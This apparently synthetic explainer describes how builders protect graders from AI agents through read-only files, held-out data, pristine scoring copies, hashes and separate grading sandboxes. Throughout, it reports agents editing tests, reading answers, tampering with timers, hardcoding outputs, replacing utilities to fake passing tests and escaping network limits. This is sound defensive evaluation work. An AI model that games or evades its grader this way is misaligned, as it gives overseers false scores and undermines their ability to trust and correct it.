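# Protecting the grader from the AI agent it grades: read-only tests, held-out data and separate checking

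## What a grader is and how an agent can reach it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. It opens and edits files, runs commands, reads the output and chooses its next action. The software around the model, called its harness, supplies these tools, runs the commands and starts the grading. A grader turns the finished work into a score or a verdict. It can be a set of software tests, a script that computes a metric, or a second model that judges the work. Developers use these scores to compare models, to decide which change to a program to keep and, in reinforcement learning, to train a model to score higher.

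Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the agent harness, which lets the model act, from the evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and grades them. In a small project, the two are often one program working in one folder. This is convenient, but it puts the grader within the agent's reach, so the score can rise without the work improving.

### One run, from instruction to score

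A lender's repository might contain four files. train.csv holds past loans, each marked repaid or defaulted. train.py fits a classifier to them and saves the resulting model. test.csv holds another 1,000 loans, 880 marked repaid and 120 marked defaulted. evaluate.py loads the saved model, collects its prediction for every loan in test.csv and writes the share of correct predictions to a results file. The benchmark in *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) uses tasks with a very similar structure, one of them on credit risk.

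The harness copies the four files into a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine with limited files, rights and network access, and tells the agent to raise the accuracy that evaluate.py reports. The agent reads the files and runs both scripts to get a starting point. Suppose the first model is right on 820 loans, or 82.0%, catching 90 of the 120 defaults and clearing 730 of the 880 good loans. The agent then edits train.py, perhaps adding the ratio of debt to income as an input, retrains, runs evaluate.py again, and keeps the edit if the accuracy went up. It stops after a few dozen rounds. The harness runs evaluate.py one last time, reads the results file and records 85.1%, with 96 defaults caught and 755 good loans cleared.

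An evaluation artifact is anything other than the agent's work that affects that figure. Here, the artifacts are evaluate.py, test.csv with its outcomes, the settings, the software libraries that evaluate.py calls, and the results file. The agent can read and write all of them. The sandbox doesn't prevent this, because it protects the rest of the lender's computers from the agent, and the grader is inside the sandbox with the agent.

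### Four routes to a false score

Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing what the task intended. An agent can do this in four ways in the lender's repository. The table compares them with honest work, assuming the lender later tests each model on 1,000 new loans with the same mix of outcomes.

| How the score rises | Recorded accuracy | Accuracy on fresh loans | Defaults caught, of 120 | What answers it |
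|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better work in train.py | 85.1% | about 85% | about 96 | – |
| Writing to the grader | up to 100% | about 82% | about 90 | A grader the agent cannot change |
| Reading the answers | up to 100% | about 82% | about 90 | Test data out of the agent's reach |
| Supplying output that the grader wrongly trusts | up to 100% | about 82% | about 90 | A separate check that accepts only plain data |
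| Satisfying a weak check | 88.0% | 88.0% | 0 | A better check |

Tampering means changing an evaluation artifact so that the score no longer measures the work, and writing to the grader is the simplest case. The agent could change how evaluate.py counts, the outcomes in test.csv, a library or the results file. To protect the score, the builder keeps a pristine copy of the grader where the agent cannot write and uses it to compute the official score. The agent can still run its own copy while it works.

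There is good evidence that restoring the test files before grading protects those files. In November 2025 Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old test logs at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real past bugs in open-source software and the project's own tests decide whether the repair counts. CAISI found models from five families or versions editing those tests, OpenAI's o4-mini most often. Every such edit failed because the harness restored the test files before grading. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding agent, distinguishes between an attempt being present and being effective, and a reviewer should count the two separately. *Truthgate* (2026) points out that benchmarks of this type run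 their tests on the repository the agent leaves behind, which the agent controls. Restoring the tests does not protect other files in it that affect how the tests run.

An agent can also read test.csv without changing any artifact. This is leakage, in which test data or answers reach the agent, or the model it trains, before grading. In the example, the agent could look up the 1,000 outcomes itself, or train.py could add the test loans to the training set, so the model would already have seen every answer. Making evaluate.py read-only prevents neither. The answers can also come from outside the repository. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a secret string, CAISI found GPT-5 and o3 fetching published solutions from the internet, and on another occasion its staff found that they had left a solution string in a configuration file the agents could open.

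Builders guard against leakage with held-out data, examples that they keep from the agent and use only for grading. A run then has a public score, which the agent sees while working, and a private score, which comes from data the agent never sees. Atinafu and Cohen treat tampering and leakage as separate failures, and in their experiment with four levels of protection, a defence against one gave no protection against the other.

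The grader also has to accept some output from the agent, at least the saved model, and using that output unchecked makes the grader vulnerable. If evaluate.py read the accuracy from a log that train.py had written, instead of computing it, the agent could put any figure there. Some file formats for saved models can also carry code that runs when the file loads, which would let the agent run code with the grader's permissions. The grader should treat the agent's output only as data to check. Anthropic's guide gives the simple example of a flight-booking agent, which may report that it has booked the flight, but the outcome to grade is whether the reservation exists in the database.

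The remedy is to run the check in a second sandbox after the agent has finished. In a step called the handoff, only named output files pass from the agent's sandbox to the grader's. Plainer files are better because simple data, such as a list of predictions, cannot run as code.

An agent can score well on a weak check without tampering with the grader or opening test.csv. Suppose it delivers a model that predicts "repaid" for every loan. The model is right on 880 of 1,000 loans, and this 88.0% beats the 85.1% that honest work earned, but the model is useless to a lender because it catches no defaults. It would still score 88.0% if the builder made evaluate.py immutable, ran it on a separate machine or used fresh held-out data with the same mix of repaid and defaulted loans. The builder has to change what the grader measures, for example by also requiring that the model catch at least 90 of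 the 120 defaults.

This route accounts for the highest rate of successful cheating that Hamin and Edelman report. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, agents must break into a server through a specified vulnerability, and the grader checks for an effect such as the server going down. Some models brought the server down by overloading it, which didn't require using the vulnerability or touching the grader. That happened in at least 4.8% of the logs, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% for each kind of cheating listed for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. There were only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes, so the figure probably reflects those tasks more than the models.

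### Why this needs no malice

These cases need not involve dishonesty, so the protections are needed even with a well-behaved model. The agent is told to raise a number and can see whether each edit raised it. An edit to evaluate.py can raise it further, and with less effort, than a week of work on train.py. Atinafu and Cohen describe the metric as having become an explicit target of optimisation. Reinforcement learning can strengthen the tendency to edit the grader, because it rewards whatever scored well in training, including behaviour whose false score went undetected.

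NIST argues that a measurement's validity depends on the evaluator's intent, and that the model's intent is a separate question. Similarly, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying deceptive intent. Every model in its analysis tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks, though none was prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of test runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The tasks involve hacking within set limits, so these rates may not apply to a job like the lender's.

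The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat less, and none of it supports waiting for better models to fix the problem. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating. *Truthgate* describes ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks altered so that no legitimate solution can pass, which makes every pass a reward hack. Frontier models often passed, and according to NIST the more capable ones generally cheated more.

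*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019, revised 2021) gives a formal definition in which an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. The definition does not require malice or awareness.

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent at step t observes the reward R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state of the world and Θ_t is the current reward function. The designer wants R(S_t; Θ*), where Θ* is the intended reward function. Ordinary work affects the reward by changing S. If the agent's actions can also change Θ, they can affect the reward through a second causal path that bypasses the work. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which an agent should bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. Two squares hold the reward function's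 weights for rocks and diamonds, and each weight flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its square. The policy with the highest observed reward sets both weights to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

A builder can audit for this by listing every evaluation artifact and asking whether the agent's actions can change it and whether a change would affect the recorded score. If both answers are yes, the builder should block the change or its effect on the score. File permissions prevent the agent from making the change. If the score is computed with a pristine copy, the agent may still edit the evaluate.py in its own folder, but the edit won't affect the recorded score. To check for leakage, the builder must also ask whether the agent can read the artifact.

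Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation will work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They prefer to design agents that have no incentive to tamper. For instance, an agent could judge every planned future by its current reward function, so that it would gain nothing by planning to change that function. Only whoever trains the model can make this design choice, so someone building a workflow around a finished model has to rely on isolation. Everitt and colleagues also concede that preventing tampering does not solve the problem of specifying a good reward, so the check may still be weak.

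### Older rules for the same problem

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the rights needed for the job. The lender's agent needs to write to train.py, read train.csv and receive a score, but it doesn't need to write to evaluate.py or read test.csv. Saltzer and Schroeder also advise starting from no access and granting each right individually, because the agent then can't access a file that someone forgot to consider.

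They distinguish permission to read from permission to write, and the unauthorised release of information from its unauthorised modification. Leakage and tampering fit those last two categories closely. The model that always predicts "repaid" fits neither, since the agent that built it stayed within its permissions. Their term "protected subsystem" describes a well-placed grader. It means procedures and data in a domain of their own, which outside programs can reach only through designated entry points. An agent could ask such a grader for a score without seeing the loans used to calculate it.

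David Clark and David Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) added a rule from bookkeeping. Important data should change only through certified procedures, and the person who certifies a procedure should not be the one who runs it. This separation of duty makes fraud harder because two people would have to cooperate to commit it. For the lender, the recorded score is the important data and evaluate.py is the procedure. Someone other than the agent should approve that script, and only the approved version should be able to write the score.

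### The order of work

The builder should protect the grader first, because a clean copy is simple to set up and stops the most direct tampering. The next step is to run the check in a second sandbox, because a clean evaluate.py that runs in the agent's sandbox still depends on libraries and settings the agent may have changed. The builder can then hide test.csv from the agent by moving it to the second sandbox.

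Hidden data still leaks a little through the scores. If an agent sees its score on the same 1,000 loans after every edit and keeps whatever raises it, it will keep some edits that raised the score only by chance. The builder therefore lets the agent see a public score often and consults the private score rarely.

The last job is to test the grader, including on work that should fail. A model that answers "repaid" every time takes a minute to write, and its score of 88.0% would have exposed the lender's weak check before any agent started work.

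## Making the grader read-only

Locking evaluate.py is of little use if the score also depends on a library or results file that the agent can edit. The builder therefore starts by listing everything that can change the score and what the agent may do with each item.

### The inventory

The simplest method is to start from the recorded number and work backwards. The lender's harness reads 85.1% from a results file, which evaluate.py wrote after loading the saved model, test.csv, a settings file and several libraries. The harness then compared the new accuracy with the old one and kept the edit, so the rule for that comparison belongs on the list too. For every new item, the builder asks what wrote it and what that program loaded, and stops when the only things left to trace are ones the agent cannot reach.

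Each item is marked writable, readable or hidden. The agent can change writable items, can look at readable items but not change them, and can do neither with hidden items. Only the agent's own work should be writable. Everything else starts as hidden and becomes readable only if the agent needs it for the job.

| Item | How it can move the score | Mark it should have |
|---|---|---|
| train.py and the saved model | They are the work under test | Writable |
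| train.csv | The model learns from it | Readable |
| evaluate.py | It counts the correct predictions | Readable |
| Settings | They include the probability above which a loan counts as a predicted default | Readable |
| Software libraries | evaluate.py uses them to load the model and compute the accuracy | Readable |
| Test-runner settings, if the lender also has software tests | They determine which tests run and which the runner skips | Readable |
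| Random seeds | A new seed gives a slightly different model and score | Readable |
| Timer and time limit | A longer training run often gives a better model | Readable |
| Rule for keeping an edit | It settles whether a small difference counts as progress | Readable |
| Results file | The harness reads the score from it | Readable |
| test.csv | It holds the answers | Hidden |
| Repository history | Old versions may contain answers | Hidden |
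| Internet access | Someone may have published the answers | Hidden |

Every file in this table was writable when the harness first copied the lender's folder into the sandbox, so the last column lists the changes to make. With test.csv hidden, the agent can still measure its progress by running evaluate.py on a few hundred loans taken out of train.csv. The last two rows are easy to forget, but *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports that an agent found answers through the repository's history or the network in 19 of 60 software-repair trials, which raised its score from 50.0% to 65.0%.

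Seeds and timers are hard to make read-only because they usually sit inside train.py, which the agent has to be able to edit. Training a model involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and the seed is a number that fixes those choices so that anyone can repeat the run. An agent that can pick the seed can try several and keep the one with the best score. In *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), an agent edits a training script all night and keeps each edit that lowers the model's error. In a Hacker News thread about the project, started by simonpure in March 2026, a commenter pointed out that the last "kept improvement" on its chart was a change of seed from 42 to 137. The change involved no tampering, but it didn't make the model better in any useful sense.

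The harness should therefore supply the seed from outside train.py, and the builder should measure how much the score varies with the seed. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a framework that measures how much the metric varies between seeds before it counts any edit as an improvement, then reruns the agent's best result with new seeds. Suppose the lender's first model, retrained with five seeds, scores 81.6%, 81.8%, 82.0%, 82.3% and 82.4%. If an edit raises the score from 82.0% to 82.3%, the seed alone could explain the difference. The rise to 85.1% is far outside that range.

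Reusing a seed doesn't always give each problem the same random numbers. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a case in which a fallback version of a program ran its jobs one after another with the same seed as before, but each problem received different random numbers. The results weren't comparable with the saved baseline until the agent restored a separate seed for each problem.

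Timing also needs protection from the agent. *ImpossibleBench* cites an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, in which OpenAI's o3 interfered with the clock function used for scoring. The remedy is to measure time from outside the agent's code. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) timed runs this way in a task where agents had to speed up the training of an image classifier, and rejected any run that missed a required accuracy.

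The rule for keeping an edit also needs protection. If the agent can decide after the fact that a gain of 0.1 points is enough, or that a small loss doesn't matter, it can report progress without touching evaluate.py. In *SoL-Pi* (2026), an agent searched for ways to make another agent cheaper to run without making it less capable. The project kept the metrics and permitted tolerances out of the searching agent's control and froze the acceptance rule before the evaluation began.

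### A rule that rests on instruction

The weakest protection is to tell the agent which files to leave alone. Karpathy's autoresearch is the simplest working example. Its prepare.py file holds fixed constants, the data preparation and the evaluation function, and the README labels it "do not modify". train.py holds the model and the training loop, where "everything is fair game" for the agent. A person writes program.md, which contains the agent's instructions. Each training run lasts five minutes, so the agent gets through about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. The metric is validation bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text it didn't train on (lower is better).

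The README describes no technical safeguard to stop the agent from editing prepare.py. It also advises users to "disable all permissions" when they start the agent, which probably means turning off the prompts that ask a person to approve each action. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a set of reading notes on the code, confirms that nothing prevents the agent from removing the time limit or changing the evaluation function.

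According to the notes, train.py imports the 300-second limit from prepare.py, stops itself when the time is up, calls the evaluation function and prints the result. It is also the one file the agent is free to edit, so the agent could change both when the run stops and what score is reported. This matters more than the missing lock, because making only prepare.py read-only would protect the evaluation function but not the reported score. The harness itself has to stop the run and evaluate the saved model.

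The notes conclude that the prompt was enough for this setup with Claude, which may well be right for a hobby project watched by its owner. ImpossibleBench suggests that how well a prompt works depends heavily on the model and the wording. It tested four prompts on its simpler tasks, where the tests contradict the written specification, and all four ended with an order in capitals not to modify the tests. Under the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest prompt told the agent to stop and explain the problem if a test conflicted with the specification, and the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

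On harder tasks, which require repairs across several files of a real program, a stricter prompt reduced cheating much less. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of these tasks under a strict prompt and 66% under a looser one, and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% and 55%. These figures include methods of cheating other than editing tests, but in every case the model passed by going against its instructions.

A good instruction is easy to add, and the most useful one seems to be permission to stop and report a problem. But an instruction shouldn't change any mark in the inventory. *The Safeguards Have to Run*, a researcher's account of automating experiments, gives the reason: "A natural-language instruction can describe a safeguard. It cannot enforce one." *BaitBench* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to see whether agents take them, gives the agent a read-only evaluator and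 the answers to the public test set, and forbids it to use those answers except through the evaluator. An inventory of that setup should still mark the answers as readable.

### File permissions

An operating system can enforce a ban on editing the grader by refusing the write. On Linux, every file has an owner and separate permissions for reading, writing and running it. The harness runs the agent under a separate account, and a different account owns evaluate.py, the settings and the libraries. The agent's account can read and run those files but not write to them. If the agent tries to overwrite evaluate.py, it gets an error regardless of its prompt.

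Read-only permissions fail if the agent owns the files or has administrator rights, because it could then change the permissions back. The folder needs protection too, since on Linux its permissions determine whether someone can replace a file inside it. Before the first real run, the builder should log in with the agent's account, try to write to every item marked readable or hidden, and confirm that each attempt fails.

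Permissions prevent accidental edits and direct tampering with the files they cover, but they don't cover everything that affects how those files run. When three frontier coding agents were given tasks they could finish only by changing something in a read-only file, they worked around the lock in 89% to 100% of runs where the source code was locked and in 40% to 94% where the tests were locked. A builder should therefore treat permissions as a first barrier and make sure the official score would still be valid if an agent got past them.

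### Hash checks that halt the run

A hash check detects a change to a file, whoever or whatever made it. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint called a digest. The commonly used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing a single character gives a very different one. The chance that two unrelated files share a digest is about 1 in 10^77, and there is no publicly known practical way to construct a second file with the same digest as a given one.

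Before the agent starts, the harness computes a digest d_i = H(f_i) for every file f_i in the inventory that should stay the same. It recomputes the digests before each official score and records the score only if they all match. Otherwise, the run halts and a person looks at what changed.

A match shows that the file contains the same bytes as when the builder recorded the digest. That is all it shows, and several things that a builder would like to know don't follow from it:

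- The file may have been wrong from the start. A matching digest for evaluate.py says nothing about whether accuracy is the right thing to measure.
- Other files may have changed. If evaluate.py calls a library to compare predictions with outcomes, that library needs a digest too.
- The computer may have run something else. The harness has to check the file that it is about to run, immediately before running it.
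- Someone may have read the file. Copying the answers out of test.csv leaves its digest exactly as it was.

The list of digests and the program that compares them belong outside the sandbox. If they are in the agent's folder, the agent can change a file and update its digest to match, so the check still passes.

Programs other than the agent can also change files during a run. An author writing for O'Reilly ran autoresearch overnight on a rented machine, where the agent did 40 experiments and kept nine. A linter, a program that automatically tidies source code, was running on the same machine and changed a learning-rate setting from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved train.py. The agent missed the change because it compared saved versions of the code and never looked at the file as it was when the run began. Experiments 30 to 38 produced nothing worth keeping, and the author lost about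 four hours of computing.

The author proposes checking the integrity of train.py before every experiment. The agent is supposed to change that file, so a digest from the start of the night would be useless. The harness would have to record a new digest each time the agent commits an edit and compare it with the file just before the run.

Halting can also waste time. If a harmless edit to a comment in evaluate.py stops autoresearch at one in the morning and nobody looks until eight, the owner loses seven hours, or about 84 experiments. For an overnight run, it is often better to record the mismatch, restore the original file and continue. Halting makes more sense when someone is available, or when the score will be used to approve something that is hard to reverse.

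### Restoring the files before scoring

Coding benchmarks also usually restore the original tests, so none of the test edits that CAISI found in its old logs worked. With one attempt per task, o4-mini edited the tests in eight of 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, or 1.6%. GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 each did so in one or two. The edits included changing the expected outputs and skipping tests that failed.

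CAISI used a language model to search the logs and checked the successful cases of cheating by hand. It warns that the search may have missed some cases, so there may have been more than the eight detected. The finding that no edit succeeded is easier to trust because it follows from how the harness works.

However, the harness can only restore the files on its list, so the builder should include settings and helper files as well as the tests. The harness should also delete anything in the grader's folders that wasn't there at the start. Otherwise, the restored files will run alongside whatever the agent has added.

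ImpossibleBench compared three levels of access to the tests on its harder tasks. By default, agents could read and edit the tests. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable versions of the tasks. In the third condition, called "read-only", the harness reverted any edited tests when it scored the work, rather than relying on file permissions to prevent edits. Legitimate performance recovered, and editing the tests no longer helped agents pass.

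How much this helps depends on how the model tends to cheat. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder modified the tests in more than 79% of their successful cheating, so the read-only condition worked particularly well for Opus 4.1. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including code that treats the tested inputs as special cases, and restoring the tests has no effect on such code.

The same gap appears in CAISI's logs. o4-mini gained nothing by editing eight test files, but it passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug. The gap also appears in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which applied Karpathy's design to recordings of Quran recitation and made the metric read-only. One of the two coding agents wrote memorised answers into its program in all three runs, and the other never did. These cases need held-out data or a better check.

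### Scoring with a pristine copy

With a pristine copy, unlike with restoring, the harness doesn't need to detect what the agent changed, because the official grader no longer includes anything in the agent's folder. This only works if the copy includes the settings and libraries as well as evaluate.py.

The CVE-Bench harness gives agents a copy of the target server's source code to study. In CAISI's logs, seven models edited that copy on at least one task to make the server easier to attack, presumably hoping to weaken the real one. This never worked, because the real server was running elsewhere.

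*1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of seven research tasks that each fit on one graphics card, shows how to adapt the autoresearch design so that the time limit and the score no longer depend on a file the agent edits. Its harness creates a separate folder for each run, with copies of the data and locked versions of prepare.py and the starting train.py. The agent starts from these and writes its own training scripts. The harness, not the training script, enforces a time limit of 40 to 120 minutes. When the agent finishes, the harness selects the best saved model and runs prepare.py itself to get the official metric.

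*Auto Research with Specialist Agents* likewise measures every score outside the code that the agents may edit. On one of its tasks, the score first appears in the printed output of a training run, so the project also protects the program that extracts it and audits the agents' edits for changes to that program or the evaluator. Otherwise, an agent could print a better score without changing the evaluator.

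For the lender, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, the builder saves evaluate.py, its settings and the exact library versions outside the agent's sandbox and records a digest for each file.
2. The harness gives the agent a read-only copy of evaluate.py for practice.
3. After each edit, the harness runs train.py with a seed and a time limit that it supplies itself.
4. The harness compares the digests of the agent's copies with the recorded ones and logs any difference, without stopping.
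5. The harness runs the pristine evaluate.py on the saved model and writes the accuracy to a results file that the agent cannot change.
6. The harness keeps or reverts the edit according to a rule fixed in advance.

Step 4 is there because an agent that edits its practice copy may be doing other things a reviewer would want to know about, though the score is protected without it. Step 5 has a weak point, since the pristine script still has to load a file the agent made. A strict builder runs that step in a separate container, as *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) does.

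### An experiment with four levels of protection

Atinafu and Cohen measured what trusted scoring code prevents and how much overhead it adds. They used three tasks: predicting credit risk from a table, recognising objects in small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and classifying the sentiment of sentences (SST-2). Each task has a training script, an evaluation script and a reference version of the metric. In each episode, the agent gets a fresh folder and proposes edits. The harness applies the edits, then trains and evaluates the model. It also logs which files the training code reads and compares the evaluation script's reported score with the score from the reference code.

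The four levels, or regimes, combine two protections. One is to compute the official score from unmodified code stored outside the folder, and the other is to block the training code from reading test data. Atinafu and Cohen call the first regime "evalhashlock", which is slightly misleading, because the unmodified code protects the score, while the hash only records that the evaluation script has changed.

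Three kinds of agent ran under each regime: a scripted attacker that always attempted both tampering and leakage, a benign control that made no edits, and two "natural" agents that received an ordinary request to improve the metric, with no suggestion that they should cheat. With 40 episodes per task for each agent and two language models, the total was 3,840 episodes.

| Regime | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded | Natural episodes compromised |
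|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Pristine scoring code | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| No reading of test data in training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results for the scripted attacker were identical for both models. Each of its figures is based on 120 episodes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 97% to 100% for overall success and 0% to 3% with both protections on. The zeros for tampering are partly a result of the design, since the harness records the trusted code's score whatever the agent has done. They show that the mechanism works as designed, and they would probably hold for a stronger agent that stayed within its folder. Atinafu and Cohen don't test escapes from the sandbox, and they note that their log can miss files read by a separate process.

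The benign controls produced no false alarms. Without protection, however, the reported and reference scores disagreed in seven of 120 episodes for one model and four of 120 for the other, even though the agent had edited nothing. Atinafu and Cohen label such cases inconclusive and count tampering only if the evaluation script has also changed. Builders should expect some mismatches like these and treat them as a reason to inspect the run, not as proof of cheating.

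The natural agents never tried to read the test data, so their runs don't show how well the second protection works. They tampered with the evaluation in half of their episodes, but that figure pools two types of agent with equal numbers of episodes, and Atinafu and Cohen never report the types separately. One type probably accounts for most or all of the tampering, though the published results can't confirm it. The rate would be one half if one type edited the evaluation script every time and the other never did. If each of the 240 episodes per model and regime had an independent 50% chance of tampering, exactly 120 would involve tampering only about 5% of the time, and both models gave the same figure. However, the abstract says "approximately" 50%, so the rate may be rounded.

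The two models are also small and weak. TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters and the Qwen model has 7 billion, and both were well out of date by 2026. Any edit to the evaluation script or to the way it reports the metric counted as an attempt, so some attempts may have been the confused edits that models of this size often make. Still, the edits weren't harmless, since the reported scores tended to exceed the true ones.

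Stronger models appear to tamper less often. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 frontier models multi-step tasks with several kinds of shortcut, including tampering with evaluation functions. Exploit rates across all the shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1. CAISI's highest figure for edited tests was 1.6%. A writable grader is still a risk despite these low rates, because NIST also cites METR's observation that models which modified tests or scoring code often succeeded. Even one false score in a loop of 100 experiments can be the one the harness keeps.

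Using both protections raised the median running time of the benign controls by about 2%. For the natural agents, the two regimes with pristine scoring code added 25% to 31%, while refusing access to test data added only a few per cent on its own. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the natural agents triggering more evaluations, each of which brought extra trusted checks.

At autoresearch's pace of 100 experiments a night, an overhead of 2% leaves time for 98, and an overhead of 25% to 31% leaves time for 76 to 80. A builder can probably reduce the higher overhead by running the pristine evaluation only when the agent's own copy shows an improvement, since the harness would revert the other edits anyway. The O'Reilly author's run kept nine experiments, discarded 28 and lost three to crashes, so it would have needed about nine pristine evaluations instead of 37. The lender would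 save less time, because its evaluate.py checks 1,000 loans in a moment.

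## Checking the work in a separate environment

The recorded accuracy can be false even when evaluate.py is unchanged and every digest on the lender's list matches, because the result also depends on the machine that runs the script. An agent that worked on that machine may have changed a program that isn't on the list or left one of its own running.

### What the agent leaves behind

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a command line. The agent replaces a common download utility. When the tests' setup step calls the replacement, it installs a test runner that reports success whatever the agent has done. Making the tests read-only would not help, because the agent doesn't edit them.

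A second problem is that programs the agent started can keep running after its last turn. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether coding agents can work like staff engineers, stops leftover processes before grading, after the automatic checks, and again after the grader finishes. The second stop is probably there because the checks run the agent's code, which can start new processes.

An agent can also interfere with grading through settings. The same benchmark ignores the repository's Git configuration when it records what the agent changed, because that configuration could hide an edit. Since its grader is a language model, the benchmark also ignores instruction files that the agent left in the workspace. For each attempt, the harness logs signs of interference, such as altered system packages or a result file that existed before grading began.

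Such a list covers only what the people who wrote it thought of. Houlamy and colleagues cite an audit in which shared environments still had working exploits after a round of patching. It is safer to grade in an environment the agent has never touched and to copy in only what the grader needs.

### Four degrees of separation

| Where the grader runs | What the agent or its code can still influence | What the protection depends on |
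|---|---|---|
| In the same process as the agent's code | The grader's memory, including the answers and the score | Nothing technical |
| Under a separate user account on the same machine | Shared programs and settings, leftover processes, free memory and processor time | File permissions and the operating system |
| In a fresh sandbox | The files that cross over, and whatever they do when the grader opens or runs them | A short list of files and correctly set limits |
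| On a separate machine | The same files, and any service that both machines use | The same list, plus network rules and credentials |

The first arrangement is easy to create by accident, for example when evaluate.py loads a saved model that contains code. Houlamy and colleagues cite a case from METR in which a model's code searched the running grader and retrieved an answer the grader had already computed.

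METR's Task Standard, a format for agent tasks, runs the scoring code in the agent's container and relies on separate user accounts to keep the agent away from that code. This separation is hard to maintain when the agent needs administrator rights to install software.

Grading in a fresh sandbox removes leftover processes, installed programs and changed settings. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) compared six standard isolation mechanisms and found that a separate grading environment removed most of the exposure on four of its seven dimensions of integrity. None of the six mechanisms helped with graders that pass work when something breaks, or with checks that measure the wrong thing.

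Moving the grader to a separate machine adds protection against flaws in the sandbox itself. Containers on one computer share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw there can expose both the agent's container and the grader's. Such escapes do happen. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) discusses a July 2026 case in which agents in an OpenAI evaluation got past their network limits, partly to learn how they were scored. But Houlamy and colleagues point out that most of the known attacks on grading use only access that the benchmark itself grants. A stronger sandbox doesn't remove that access. For the lender, moving from a separate account to a fresh sandbox is probably worth much more than moving from a fresh sandbox to a second machine.

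A harness can also fit two rows of the table. Inspect AI, a widely used evaluation framework, runs its scorers outside the agent's sandbox, but a scorer that needs to run the agent's code typically does so in the sandbox where the agent worked. The SWE-bench harness tests each repair in a fresh container, then reads the verdict from a log that the repaired code can write to. A reviewer therefore needs to check both where the agent's code runs during grading and where the verdict is computed.

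### The handoff, step by step

Suppose the lender asks for the classifier as a scorecard, a small file that gives each input a number of points. evaluate.py can apply the points itself, so none of the agent's code has to run. The handoff then has six steps:

1. **Stop the agent.** The harness shuts down the agent's whole sandbox, including background processes.
2. **Copy the named files.** It copies scorecard.json to storage outside the sandbox, and nothing else.
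3. **Validate the copy.** The file must be an ordinary file and not a link to another one, be smaller than 100 kilobytes, and contain only known input names, each with one finite number.
4. **Start a clean grader.** A new sandbox starts from a saved image that holds evaluate.py, its libraries and test.csv. It has no network access.
5. **Score.** evaluate.py applies the scorecard to the 1,000 loans and counts the correct predictions.
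6. **Write the verdict where the agent cannot.** The harness records the accuracy in its own storage, with digests of the scorecard and the grader.

In a loop with dozens of rounds, the harness can't shut the agent down for every score. *VibeTraining-Bench* instead runs a grading service in a separate container, and the agent requests validation scores through a controlled interface. The lender's harness could do the same and repeat steps 2 to 6 each time the agent requests a score.

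The list of files in step 2 takes the most judgement. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) treats the list as part of the defence, because a list that is too broad brings tampered inputs or runnable dependencies into the clean sandbox along with the work. The paper generates a first draft of the list automatically by running a known good solution in a disposable sandbox and noting which files change. A person should still shorten the draft, since a solution also changes caches and logs that no grader needs.

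Zheng and colleagues describe a task from Terminal-Bench 3.0 in which the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The grader was isolated and rebuilt the project from scratch, but the source the agent was allowed to submit included a setting that switched off the check the grader relied on, so a false proof received full marks. Rejecting that setting would fix this one task, but a more general remedy is for the grader to supply every setting itself and accept only the proof from the agent.

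Step 3 has to check the copy, because a process in the agent's sandbox could change the original between the check and the copying. It also has to limit both the size of the file and the values in it. Houlamy and colleagues found that one of their own graders reserved memory based on a number reported by the submission, so a huge number could have exhausted the machine's memory. Size limits depend on the task. Prime Intellect, whose software can run tasks of this type, allows 32 mebibytes in total by default and advises raising the limit for trained models.

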